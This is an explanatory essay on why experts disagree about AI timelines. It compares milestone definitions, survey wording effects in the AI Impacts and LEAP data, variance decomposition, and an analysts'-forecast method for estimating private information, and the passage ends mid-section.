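# What expert disagreement about AI timelines reveals about private information

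## What is being forecast, and three reasons experts may differ

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do every job that people now do. AI researchers, economists, investors and professional forecasters make these forecasts, and governments and companies use them to plan. Some well-informed people expect machines to overtake human experts within two or three years, while other equally well-informed people expect it to take decades. Economists have long studied why forecasters of inflation or company profits disagree even though they read much the same news, and some of their findings also apply to AI.

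In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. Erdil put the chance that such a loop would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil attributed the gap to one assumption, that AI systems doing research could keep finding large improvements while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. He thought there was too little evidence for this. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027,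 and expected progress to accelerate from there.

This gap looks much smaller in probabilities than in dates. A single piece of evidence four times as likely to appear if the explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% (odds of one to four) to 50% (even odds). Both men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. But Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo, by Patel's account, expects superintelligence in 2027. Some of that thirteen-year difference may exist because full automation and superintelligence are different events.

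### A distribution over years

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches the milestone, including the probability that it never does. A single date, usually the median (the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not), leaves most of this out. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which went to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, therefore asked each respondent for three points on the distribution. Respondents gave either the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chances of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years.

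Headline dates can also depend on an unstated condition, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a median arrival year of 2050 and a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. Anyone who holds all of these views gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by some time in the late 2050s.

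### The milestones

Two forecasts conflict only if they are about the same event, and AI experts forecast several different events. The main ones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labor (FAOL), AGI and transformative AI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in the AI Impacts wording | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility |
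| FAOL, in the AI Impacts wording | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people | Feasibility |
| AGI, as OpenAI defines it in its charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Capability |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Capability, price and commercial release |
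| Transformative AI | AI changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Effect on society |

The exact definitions of these milestones matter. AI Impacts told respondents to judge HLMI by feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An older survey used the same label for an easier milestone, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts had asked only whether the machines could be built.

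Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined by its effect, whatever sort of machine produces it. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* while choosing priorities for a charitable funder, and he meant it to be less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. Under his definition, an AI that greatly accelerated a few important sciences could qualify even if it were useless at most jobs. Conversely, a company might build HLMI and then, for reasons of law, cost or caution, change little with it for years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

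### Two forecasters

Suppose A and B forecast HLMI on the same day, using an identically worded definition. A's distribution centers on 2032, with an 80% chance that HLMI arrives between 2029 and 2035. B's centers on 2044, with an 80% chance between 2039 and 2049.

Between-forecaster disagreement, D, is the variance of the central forecasts. A's and B's central forecasts each lie six years from their midpoint of 2038, so D is six squared, or 36. Within-forecaster uncertainty, W, is the average variance of the distributions each forecaster states. If both distributions are bell-shaped, W is about 10. A and B therefore disagree by much more than the uncertainty either one states. They could have reached these forecasts in at least three ways.

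**A has evidence that B lacks.** A works at an AI company and last month watched an unreleased model finish a two-week research project without help. B has never heard of it. This result is private information, meaning evidence about the outcome that one forecaster has and others lack. Public information is evidence that all the forecasters being compared can see. If A could show B the result, B's forecast would move toward A's, closing the part of the gap that the result had caused. B may have private information too, perhaps from an unpublished trial in which AI agents kept failing at ordinary office work.

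In practice, it is hard to say what counts as private information. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and that this view drew on a large number of undocumented conversations, many of them with three young researchers he trusted. He could not feasibly share it all, so readers could not tell how much of it was facts that outsiders lacked and how much was an interpretation of public results.

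**A and B read the same evidence differently.** Suppose A has not seen the unreleased model, and both look at a public chart from METR, an organization that tests AI models. The chart tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out both readings in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The length had doubled about every seven months over the whole record and about every four months in 2024 and 2025, and A extends the trend to month-long projects and then whole jobs. B replies that the tasks all come from software engineering, where success is easy to check, and that most work is messier. A and B disagree because they have different models, even though they have the same facts. A model here is the set of assumptions a forecaster uses to turn evidence into a forecast.

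Close colleagues do this as well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time on METR's measure at 4 months, while his co-author Eli Lifland puts it at 4.5. Over ten doublings, that makes a difference of five months. Some assumptions cannot come from the chart, such as how long a task AI must handle before a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length from three years to one, which at a steady doubling every four months brings the date forward by about six months.

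A and B may also have different priors, which are their beliefs before taking the evidence into account. B might base a prior on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, while A might base one on how fast software spreads. When the evidence is weak, a forecast depends mostly on the prior, so two people can still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

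Sarma and colleagues hold that a substantial part of the disagreement about AGI is of this persistent kind, because people with similar training, in the same organizations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But this observation comes from a literature review, and no one ran an experiment to equalize what those people knew. Two colleagues at the same company may have seen different models and heard different rumors.

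**Both are too sure.** At most one of the two ranges can contain the year in which HLMI arrives. If A had said 2028 to 2050 and B had said 2030 to 2070, with the same central dates, their forecasts would have looked like two rough guesses about something nobody knows well. Overconfidence means stating a range that is too narrow for one's actual errors. A well-calibrated person's stated probabilities, by contrast, match how often the outcomes occur, so about eighty of a hundred 80% ranges from that person contain the truth. Narrow ranges do not by themselves push the central dates apart, but overrating evidence does. If A treats one impressive test as stronger evidence than it is, A's central date moves too far and A becomes too certain of it.

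Real answers also contain noise, which is variation that reflects neither evidence nor considered belief. Expert A might skim the question and answer only about software jobs, or expert B might pick 2044 on Monday but would have picked 2050 on Thursday. Karnofsky complained mainly that people answering the surveys available at the time seemed to do so off the cuff, with little or no attempt to break the problem into parts.

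Experts may also state forecasts they don't believe. An executive who is raising money has a reason to name an early date, while an academic known for skepticism has a reason to name a late one. Sarma and colleagues raise the same worry about prediction markets, where people with a stake in AI companies might trade to influence the public narrative about timelines.

The same pattern can fit nearly all of these explanations. In interviews with 25 leading researchers, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The company researchers may have seen more evidence. But people who already expect explosive growth are also more likely to join such a company, and once there they hear every day how their colleagues expect AI to develop, and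 may own shares. The interviews alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the cause matters

Anyone planning around A's and B's forecasts needs to combine them, and the right way to do so depends on why they differ.

Private information should be added up. Suppose A and B both start at 20% for some event, and each then sees a separate, independent test result that is four times as likely if the event is coming than if it isn't. Each person's odds move from one-to-four to even, so both forecasts, and their average, are 50%. Someone who had seen both results would have odds of four-to-one, or 80%, so averaging the forecasts leaves out half of the evidence.

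If A and B differ because they use rival models, there is no private information to combine. A's model may be right, or B's, or neither, so an honest summary puts some probability around 2032 and some around 2044. Averaging the two would give 2038, a year outside both of their ranges.

Plain averaging works well when the disagreement is noise, because slips and hasty guesses that lean in no particular direction largely cancel over a few hundred people. The remedy for overconfidence is to widen the ranges. A planner who mistakes noise for private information ends up falsely certain, and one who makes the opposite mistake discards the best evidence available.

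### What economists can lend, and what they cannot

Economists began studying disagreement among forecasters for practical reasons. Central banks watch what professional forecasters expect of inflation and growth, and investors watch what analysts expect of company earnings. When those forecasts spread out, the future may have become harder to predict, or some forecasters may have information that others lack, and a bank or an investor would want to act differently in the two cases. The data are also unusually good, because many of the same people forecast the same quantity every quarter and the true figure comes out within months. Researchers can therefore compare D and W with the crowd error, the gap between the average forecast and the outcome, over many rounds and estimate how much of the spread came from real information.

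The definitions of D and W apply easily to AI timelines, as does much of the reasoning about when people should change their minds after seeing each other's evidence. Two differences limit how far the rest of the reasoning applies.

HLMI, as worded above, has not been resolved, so nobody can measure the error in forecasts of it yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Shorter-run AI forecasts can be scored sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a set of them with eighteen months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. D does not measure shared errors like this, because people can agree closely and all be wrong.

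The other difference, which will remain even after HLMI arrives, is that it arrives only once. An earnings analyst makes a new forecast every quarter, and forty quarters of results show whether the analyst's ranges are too narrow. Everyone who forecasts HLMI faces the same single outcome. If it comes in 2033, B's forecast will have been far off, but a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% range misses one time in five, so one miss isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from bad judgment. People may not even agree that HLMI has arrived. The answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI depends on whether more than half of its own panelists say that AGI exists.

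## How wide the spread is, and how much comes from the wording of questions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and the results of the latest round came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that round, held in December 2024, it asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI appears to have solved one such problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

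An error that most respondents share doesn't explain why their answers differ. The 2023 round is more useful for explaining the differences, despite its age, because *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the raw answers separately for each wording of the questions.

### The raw answers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could find contact details for who had published at one of six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15%, or 2,778 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would not affect who replied, and respondents were paid $50. The replies may skew slightly towards later dates, because researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part and, as a group,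 expected HLMI sooner.

The whole survey took about 15 minutes. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most were probably giving a quick professional judgment rather than working through a model of AI progress.

AI Impacts randomly assigned questions to respondents. Some forecast HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others forecast FAOL, which concerns occupations. AI Impacts also asked half of the respondents to name years for set probabilities (the "fixed probabilities" form) and the other half to give probabilities for set numbers of years (the "fixed years" form).

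| 2023 question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years to a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Years to a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years to a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years to a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
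| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

About one in seven researchers thought the chance of HLMI would reach 50% by 2030, and about one in seven thought it would not reach 50% until 2073 or later. Researchers who gave probabilities instead of years were just as divided. The middle 70% of their answers for the chance of HLMI within 40 years ranged from 10% to 95%.

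Beyond those percentiles, a few people gave enormous numbers. As a result, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, against a median of 20. For FAOL the mean was 784,000 years. Any statistic that depends on the average year, including the ordinary variance, therefore mostly reflects a handful of respondents.

Charts of the survey can also make opinion look more uniform than it is. Earlier write-ups showed a 95% confidence band around the average curve. That band indicates how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because so many people responded. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

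Opinion on FAOL was split as well as widely spread. Adamczewski fitted a curve to each person's three answers and used it to estimate the chance they gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100. The results fell into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost nobody. Answers about HLMI were not as strongly split. Small errors in answering would widen a single cluster but not divide it in two, so the respondents must have differed either in what they believed or in what they took FAOL to mean.

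### What changing the wording does

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the people who saw HLMI and the people who saw FAOL were alike on average. Each group had a similar share of company insiders, academics, optimists and people who had seen an unreleased model. A large gap between the two groups' typical answers must therefore come from the questions, not from differences in private information, priors or models of AI progress.

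*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a combined forecast from the 2023 survey that reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only in 2116. The two dates should be close. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The paper accepts that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

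The raw answers differ just as sharply. In the fixed-years form, the median answer for the chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% among respondents asked about HLMI and 2% among those asked about FAOL. Moving one person from 2% to 30% would take evidence about 21 times as likely if automation were coming within 20 years as if it weren't. A ratio of only four would roughly close the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo on an intelligence explosion. So rewording a question can shift answers more than a very informative experiment would.

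The two versions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that human science would continue without major negative disruption, which should make their dates a little earlier. The people forecasting FAOL first answered questions about particular occupations, and may have had the hardest jobs in mind when they reached the final question. These differences make it harder to say which feature of the questions caused the gap. Private information still doesn't explain it, because AI Impacts assigned the whole block of questions at random.

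The form of the answer also matters, even for the same milestone. The median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance only within 40. The same happened with ordinary jobs. When asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Only about 15% of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50% named a year after 2043, so a typical view in the first group would have been unusually late in the second.

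Commentators disagree about what to do with the conflicting answers. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, recommends treating 2047 as what researchers think and ignoring 2116, except to compare it with answers to similar wordings in other years. Zvi argues that it makes no sense for machines to outperform people at every task in 2047 but take until 2116 to automate every occupation. That is a good reason to think the two numbers can't both be right, but a weaker reason to prefer 2047, because thinking about whole occupations might remind people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about tasks.

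Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and to weight them equally. Combined with his other analytical choices, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Of seven academic works he found that cited either of the survey's two dates, six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might describe expert opinion on the question as "undefined or unstable". That is a reasonable view when trying to explain disagreement, because if a researcher would have said 20 years to one version and 70 to another, it isn't clear which number a colleague disagrees with.

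Changes over time are easier to interpret because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. The combined forecast in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) put HLMI 37 years away. For FAOL, the 2022 forecast was 142 years, or 2164. In 2023 the forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Both were about a third shorter, although the predicted dates moved by very different amounts. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was public information. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023, up from two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

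In both of those years the FAOL wait was nearly four times as long as the HLMI wait. The wording seems to have multiplied everyone's answer by a similar factor without changing how they responded to news. The factor was smaller in the 2016 round, when the combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 100 years for FAOL in that round, a little over twice as long.

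### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, and members of the general public answer the same questions. Topics include benchmark scores, robotics, security and AI's effects on the economy.

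Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will say before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The institute also reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 for the experts, again assuming that it happens. These two years describe how unsure the typical expert is. They don't mean that a quarter of experts expect AGI by 2039 and another quarter expect it after 2065. The institute would have reported the same numbers if every expert had given this same forecast and there had been no disagreement. It could also have reported them if the experts' central dates ran from 2030 to 2090.

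Even within one announcement, the milestone's definition varies. The main text compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile and limits the AI's cost. A footnote sets no cost limit but requires more skill, with a product on the market that outperforms the very best people at nearly all non-physical work.

In the same weeks, the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. Their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, times a 25% chance that, if so, it arrives by 2039). One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, which may explain some of the difference. Different information can't explain it, because the same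 panel made both forecasts. Unlike the answers about HLMI and FAOL, these two should differ, because AI could change society as much as agriculture did while still failing at some office occupation.

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about what its answers meant. The institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, AI could outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

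A commenter under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody could derive a probability from these answers. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win, so a predicted share of votes isn't a chance of winning. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress by 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance of hardly any progress. Both should answer 23%, though they expect very different futures. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

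The AGI question avoids this problem because more than half of the panel either will or won't agree by 2100, and the panelists gave a probability for that. But they still had to predict their colleagues' standards as well as the technology. Two people who expect identical machines in 2040 could give different dates because one thinks the panel will be reluctant to call them AGI.

### Splitting the spread into two parts

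The law of total variance exactly separates one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Suppose forecaster A thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2034, while B thinks it equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2048. A's average date is 2032, and both possible years are two years from it, so the variance of A's forecast is two squared, or 4. B's average is 2044, and both years are four years from it, so the variance is 16. Within-forecaster uncertainty, W, is the average of 4 and 16, or 10. As in the earlier example, the two average dates are each six years from their midpoint, 2038, so between-forecaster disagreement, D, is again 36.

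Now pool the two forecasts with equal weight. HLMI might arrive in 2030, 2034, 2040 or 2048, each with a probability of one in four. These years lie 8, 4, 2 and 10 years from 2038. The squares of those distances are 64, 16, 4 and 100, and their average is 46, which is exactly W plus D:

**Total variance = W + D**

The arithmetic for A shows why this works. The average squared distance of A's two years from 2038 is 40, which is the sum of A's own variance, 4, and the square of the six years between A's average and the group's, 36. These two parts make up the whole total because A's years lie equally far above and below A's average, so those differences cancel. For B, the sum is 16 plus 36, or 52, and the average of 40 and 52 is 46. The law holds for any number of forecasters and any distributions with finite variance, as long as each person's central forecast is the mean, not the median.

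In this example, disagreement makes up 78% of the total. For LEAP's experts, the Forecasting Research Institute found a nearly even split, with 49% of the variance within forecasters and 51% between them. Someone who relied on a single typical expert's range would therefore see about half of the panel's total variance. Measured by standard deviation, which is in the same units as the forecast, that range would be about 70% as wide as the range from pooling everyone.

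The even split could arise if well-calibrated experts held different evidence, or if overconfident experts all held the same evidence and read it differently. Some of D is also likely to be noise. LEAP's panelists had answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 nine months before the 2026 wave. Between the two waves, the experts' average rose by only 0.20 of a level on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. But 15% of the people who answered both times went up by more than a whole level, and 11% went down by more than one. Some of them may have learned something or changed their minds for good reasons. Still, everyone had watched the same nine months of public progress, and such large moves in both directions are what one would expect if people only roughly remember or reconstruct what they think.

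The law of total variance can also split a spread by wording instead of by person, which gives a rough measure of how much the wording contributes to the spread in the AI Impacts results. A few of the 2023 answers for the number of years to a 50% chance were enormous, so it makes sense to use the logarithm of the years, which counts going from 10 years to 20 as much as going from 100 to 200. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped on that scale, the 15th and 85th percentiles imply a variance of about 0.90 among people forecasting HLMI and 1.23 among people forecasting FAOL, for an average of 1.07.

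The two medians, 20 and 70 years, are 1.25 apart in natural logarithms. If equal numbers of people had seen each wording, that gap would add the square of half of 1.25, or 0.39, to the variance, bringing the total to 1.46. The difference between HLMI and FAOL would then account for about 27% of the total. The same calculation for the form of the answer, using HLMI medians of 20 and 40 years and assuming a similar spread in both groups, gives about 12%.

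Even with one of the largest wording effects in the field, nearly three-quarters of the spread is among people who read identical words. Wording explains a good deal of why published dates differ, but much less of why individual researchers disagree. The remaining spread could include private information, but it also includes everything else that varies from person to person, such as their models, their readings of the same words, and answers made up on the spot.

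### Comparing one source with another

Most readers meet these forecasts as a list of dates from different organizations, with the definitions stripped off.

| Source | Who answered | What they forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
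| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The AI Impacts researchers' date for HLMI falls in the same year as the LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI only because differences between the two forecasts happen to offset one another. HLMI covers physical work, so it should arrive later than AGI as LEAP defines it. The LEAP date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later without that assumption. The forecasts were also made two and a half years apart, during a period of rapid progress. With slightly different questions, the same people might have given dates decades apart.

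Apparent disagreement needs the same caution. Sarma and colleagues contrast the survey's 2047 date with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s. That gap is 8 to 17 years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the researchers' date by 69 years. The markets and models also use later data and other definitions of AGI. A gap of that size isn't evidence that one group has private information until someone has asked both groups the same question at the same time.

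Who answers can matter as much as the definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, loosely describes the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. They may follow the evidence more closely than the average conference author, but people who expect HLMI soon also have more reason to go into AI safety work and to fill in a survey about AI.

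## Estimating private information from spread and error

Even when experts answer the same question in the same month, we can't tell from the spread of their answers alone how much of it comes from private information. Accounting researchers had this problem with analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Under some strong assumptions, they solved it by also measuring how far the average forecast was from actual earnings. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) shows how to combine the two measures.

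### The signal model

Suppose a group of people forecast a number, such as the best AI system's score on a mathematics test at the end of the year. Everyone sees the same public information, so they all start from the same estimate. Each person also sees one private clue, and the errors in different people's clues are unrelated.

Barron and colleagues measure the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. A clue that typically misses by 10 points has a variance of 100 and a precision of 0.01. Below, h is the precision of the public information and s is the precision of each private clue.

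The best forecast is an average of the public estimate and the private clue, weighted by precision. If p is the public estimate and zᵢ is person i's clue, then:

**Forecast of person i = (h·p + s·zᵢ) / (h + s)**

Let y be the eventual outcome and eᵢ the error in person i's clue, so that zᵢ = y + eᵢ. Subtracting the forecast from y gives that person's error:

**Error of person i = h(y − p)/(h + s) − s·eᵢ/(h + s)**

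The first term is the same for everyone, because everyone started from p. The second term is different for each person, so it alone produces disagreement. Since eᵢ has a variance of 1/s, the expected between-forecaster disagreement is:

**D = s² × (1/s) / (h + s)² = s/(h + s)²**

(D here is the sample variance, which divides by N − 1 instead of N, where N is the number of forecasters. The difference matters only in small groups.)

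Averaging the N forecasts leaves the first term of the error as it was and divides the variance of the second by N. The expected squared crowd error, SE, is therefore:

**SE = h/(h + s)² + s/(N(h + s)²)**

The method works because private and shared errors affect the forecasts differently. One expert happens to try a new model on its best subject and guesses high, while another tries it on its worst subject and guesses low. These private errors widen the spread of forecasts, but they nearly cancel in an average of several hundred people. If all of them read the same misleading leaderboard, every forecast is off in the same direction, and the shared error remains in the average.

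### Working backwards

A researcher can observe D and the crowd error, and wants to know h and s. The second part of SE is just D/N, so SE − D/N leaves the shared part, h/(h + s)². Adding D to that gives V, the expected squared error of a single forecaster:

**V = (1 − 1/N)D + SE = 1/(h + s)**

Because D = s/(h + s)², D is also equal to s times V squared. The same goes for h and the shared part. Hence:

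**Private precision: s = D/V²**

**Public precision: h = (SE − D/N)/V²**

The private share of a typical forecaster's information, s/(h + s), is D/V. The formulas for s and h assume that everyone's private clue is equally good. Barron and colleagues defend this assumption for earnings analysts because most studies had found no significant differences in accuracy among them. It is harder to defend for a panel where only some people work at AI companies.

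Here are two imaginary panels of 100 people forecasting a test score. Public information alone would leave both panels off by about 10 points.

| | Panel with vague clues | Panel with sharp clues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a private clue | 20 points | 5 points |
| Public precision, h | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Private precision, s | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Weight each person gives the clue | 20% | 80% |
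| Disagreement, D | 16 | 16 |
| Expected squared crowd error, SE | 64.16 | 4.16 |
| One person's expected squared error, V | 80 | 20 |
| Private share, D/V | 20% | 80% |

Forecasts have the same spread in both panels, a standard deviation of 4 points. People in the first panel have poor clues, so they sensibly stay close to the public estimate. In the second, they have good clues and have all moved most of the way to the truth. We can tell the panels apart only by their crowd error, which is about 8 points in the first and 2 in the second.

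Between these two cases, disagreement is higher. If private clues were as precise as the public information, D would be 25. As private evidence improves, forecasts first spread apart and then converge. Barron and colleagues criticize the common practice of treating the spread of forecasts as a direct measure of either uncertainty or lack of consensus, because the spread depends on both.

The first panel's average forecast also leaves much information unused. Someone who saw all 100 clues could predict the score to within about 2 points, but the average misses by about 8 because each person gives a clue only a fifth of the weight. Some pooling rules are designed to correct for this.

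### FrontierMath at the end of 2025

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems written by experts. Its first three tiers run from advanced undergraduate problems to specialist research. In the first wave of LEAP, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the highest score that any AI model would achieve on those tiers by the end of the year, and told them that the best score so far was 19%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert predicted 31%, and that the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 27.3% to 37.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark.

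In a bell-shaped distribution the middle half covers about 1.35 standard deviations. A middle half 10.2 points wide therefore implies a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, and D is about 57. The median missed by 9.7 points, which is 94 when squared. With a panel of 339 experts, D/N is too small to matter. The rest is arithmetic:

- V is 57 + 94, or 151.
- Private precision is 57/151², or 0.0025.
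- Public precision is 94/151², or 0.0041.
- The private share is 57/151, or 38%.

On these numbers, a forecast based only on public information would miss by about 16 points, and one based only on a typical expert's private information would miss by about 20. For comparison, a study by Donal Byard, cited by Barron and colleagues, applied their method to earnings analysts and found that private information made up 20% of the total precision a year before an earnings announcement and 56% immediately before it.

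The LEAP experts also gave ranges, which allow a partial check. If they judged their own uncertainty correctly, W should be about equal to V, since both describe how far one person's forecast is likely to miss. The median expert put the 25th percentile at 23.3% and the 75th at 41.3%, which implies a W of about 178, reasonably close to the V of 151.

Members of the public did worse on the same check. Their median forecast was 27%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 22% to 35%, so D was about 93 and the squared crowd error was 188. The private share is 33%, close to the experts' figure, but V is 281, while their stated ranges imply a W of only 124. Both groups were forecasting the same score, and anything that made it surprisingly high would have increased both groups' errors, so this isn't a second test of the method.

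The 38% figure is much less reliable than it looks, because the formula needs the mean forecast and the calculation above uses the median. The experts' answers extended further above 31% than below it, so the mean was probably a little higher. If the mean was 33%, the private share would be 49%.

A more serious problem is that SE is an expected value, the average over many questions like this one, and a single outcome is weak evidence about that average. The same forecasts would have given a private share of 78% if the best score had been 35%, and 14% if it had been 50%. A best score of exactly 31% would have implied that public information was worthless. Assuming bell-shaped errors, a 90% confidence interval for SE runs from about 24 to about 24,000, so the interval for the private share runs from less than 1% to 70%.

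Forecasts of other benchmarks show how much luck affects the size of a single miss. In the survey of junior AI professionals that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 missed by 0.7 points on FrontierMath, 7 on a test of software engineering, 13 on a test of computer use and 20 on a test of cybersecurity. The largest squared error is about 800 times the smallest. A researcher who had only one of these questions could conclude that the forecasters had almost no shared error or a great deal, depending on the question.

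Barron and colleagues therefore tell researchers to pool many observations. Estimating SE to within about 20% requires roughly 50 independent questions. Earnings researchers have thousands of companies to draw on. AI benchmarks are also plentiful, but fifty of them may provide much less evidence than fifty companies, because benchmark scores tend to rise together when models improve. A single surprisingly good year can make dozens of forecasts too low at once.

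### How mistakes can pass for information

More questions would fix the problem of luck, but not failures of the model's assumptions, some of which make private information look larger than it is and others smaller.

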